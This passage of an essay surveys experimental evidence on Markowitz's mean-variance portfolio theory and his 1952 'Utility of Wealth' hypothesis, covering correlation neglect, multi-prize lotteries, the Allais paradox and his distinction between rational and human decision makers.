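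The students often chose inefficient portfolios, and practice didn't make this less common. They frequently switched between the two assets, were influenced by previous results, and asked for useless information. Since returns were normally distributed, these results count against both the mean-variance rule and expected utility with risk aversion.

In *Experimental Tests of the Separation Theorem and the Capital Asset Pricing Model*, Kroll, Levy and Rapoport (1988) gave each person up to 300 problems involving three risky assets. Most people diversified, as Markowitz had said investors do, but changes in the variances and covariances did not affect their choices. Theory predicts that adding a safe asset will lead everyone to hold the risky assets in the same proportions, but this did not happen. Performance improved when the experimenters paid ten times as much.

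Covariance is central to Markowitz's argument for diversification, so it is a serious problem for his hypothesis if people ignore it. *Correlation Neglect in Financial Decision Making* reports that people neglect it even after passing a test of whether they understand how the assets move together. Many divide their money equally among the available assets. This spreads their money, but it could leave them with sixty railway shares that tend to rise and fall together.

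Experience may help people choose portfolios. Diao and Rieskamp (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Portfolio Decisions*, had 72 students divide money among two shares and a safe bond that paid 2 per cent. One share had a mean return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 6, and the other had a mean of 9 per cent and a standard deviation of 14. The students knew these figures but not the correlation between the shares, which was 0.8, zero or −0.8 depending on the group. They invested for 30 periods, saw the results after each one, and repeated the task three times.

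If the shares are uncorrelated, the best mix has about three dollars in the safer share for every dollar in the riskier one. If the correlation is 0.8, a mean-variance investor who is content with a return of 6 per cent or less should hold none of the riskier share. The three groups invested differently, and so did groups in a second experiment whose members didn't know the means and variances either. A model of learning from past returns, adjusted for risk and for differences between the shares, predicted their choices best. The students thus responded to correlation without having to calculate an efficient frontier. Diao and Rieskamp also cite experiments by Peter Bossaerts and Charles Plott, in which investors' portfolios in repeated markets gradually approached those predicted by the Sharpe-Lintner capital asset pricing model.

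### "The Utility of Wealth"

In 1952 Markowitz also published another theory of how people behave. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had tried to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets. Starmer (2004) recounts in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* that they kept the expected utility maxim but used a utility function with both concave and convex segments. A person's position on that curve depends on total wealth, so someone whose wealth falls in a convex segment should want to make large fair bets.

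In *The Utility of Wealth*, Markowitz kept expected utility but measured gains and losses from a person's customary wealth. According to a University of Oxford summary of a talk on the paper, he also assumed that utility is bounded above and below.

Markowitz based the shape of the utility function on asking people he knew whether they would rather have a sum for certain or one chance in ten of getting ten times as much. They tended to gamble when the sum was small and take the certain sum when it was large. With debts they did the opposite, preferring to pay a small sum for certain but gambling to avoid a large one. INFORMS (2024), a professional society for operations research, notes that this was an unsystematic survey of middle-income colleagues, as Markowitz freely admitted.

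The two options in each of these questions have the same mean, but only the gamble has any variance. One chance in ten of winning 10 dollars, for example, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. An investor following the mean-variance rule should therefore always take the certain sum or pay the certain debt. Markowitz published this rule in the same year as his theory of people who accept some fair bets. He didn't contradict himself, because he had recommended the rule for investment and not for speculation, but his own evidence shows that it doesn't describe choice under risk in general.

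Fabozzi and colleagues write that the idea of customary wealth became a pillar of prospect theory. But Markowitz's theory averages utilities using the actual probabilities, so it obeys the independence axiom and can't explain the Allais choices, whatever shape the utility function has. Later research has found that the pattern of choices he predicted doesn't fit everyone. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation* sorts people into "Markowitzians", "non-Markowitzians", the "Cautious" and the "Audacious". It explains changes in the sizes of these groups using a version of prospect theory in which people differ in how they value outcomes and weigh probabilities.

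Expected utility also doesn't explain why real lotteries commonly offer many prizes. Markowitz asserted in 1952 that an expected utility maximiser would never prefer a lottery with several prizes to every lottery with one prize, and he gave two proofs in his 2010 essay *Portfolio Theory: As I Still See It*. An example shows why this is true for fair lotteries. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and offers a 0.5 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of 50. This is the same as tossing a coin to decide between two tickets, one with a 1 per cent chance of 100 and the other with a 2 per cent chance of 50. Its expected utility is the average of theirs, so it can't be better than both. The mean-variance rule doesn't explain lotteries with many prizes either, because it rejects all three tickets.

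### Rational and human decision makers

The 2010 essay separates hypotheses about actual financial behaviour from the theory of ideal rational behaviour. In his later work, Markowitz contrasted the error-free *rational* decision maker of *Risk–Return Analysis* with the *human* decision maker, who makes mistakes and often fails to maximise expected utility.

He treated the common Allais choices as human error because they violate one of the axioms, which he accepted as conditions that a rational person's preferences must meet. On this view, a person who gives the common answers changes their mind about the same 11 tickets because of 89 others that pay the same whichever gamble they choose. By the same standard, anyone who penalized variance for its own sake would also be in error, since doing so violates the same axiom.

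Savage's reaction supports Markowitz's view. Machina recounts that Savage gave the common answers when he first saw a version of the problem with somewhat smaller prizes, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. If everyone did the same, we could reasonably compare these choices to arithmetic mistakes, which people correct once someone points them out.

Most people do not react this way. Three sets of researchers gave subjects written arguments for and against the expected utility answers, and none found a predominant shift towards those answers. In Kenneth MacCrimmon's experiments of 1968, about 60 per cent of subjects initially conformed to the independence axiom. When they read arguments for both sides, only 20 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in another chose the argument for the axiom. Conformity rose to 75 per cent after interviews with MacCrimmon, but Slovic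 and Tversky suspected that his own belief in the axioms had influenced the subjects. Markowitz therefore can't rely on people's considered judgement to show that the Allais choices are errors, and Allais himself thought a rational person could make them. These results don't prove that the axiom is wrong, however, since people can persist in a mistake.

Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that the appeal of the axioms of expected utility was indirect evidence that people obey them. Starmer replies that people can fail to follow a principle in practice even if they would not deliberately violate it. Savage endorsed the independence axiom but still violated it the first time he faced Allais's question.

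Markowitz also made at least one important financial decision without his own method, when he divided his retirement contributions equally between stocks and bonds. In an article for the fund company Avantis Investors, his friend Meir Statman quotes Markowitz's explanation: "My intention was to minimize my future regret." An equal split requires no estimates of means, variances or covariances, and many subjects in portfolio experiments use the same shortcut.
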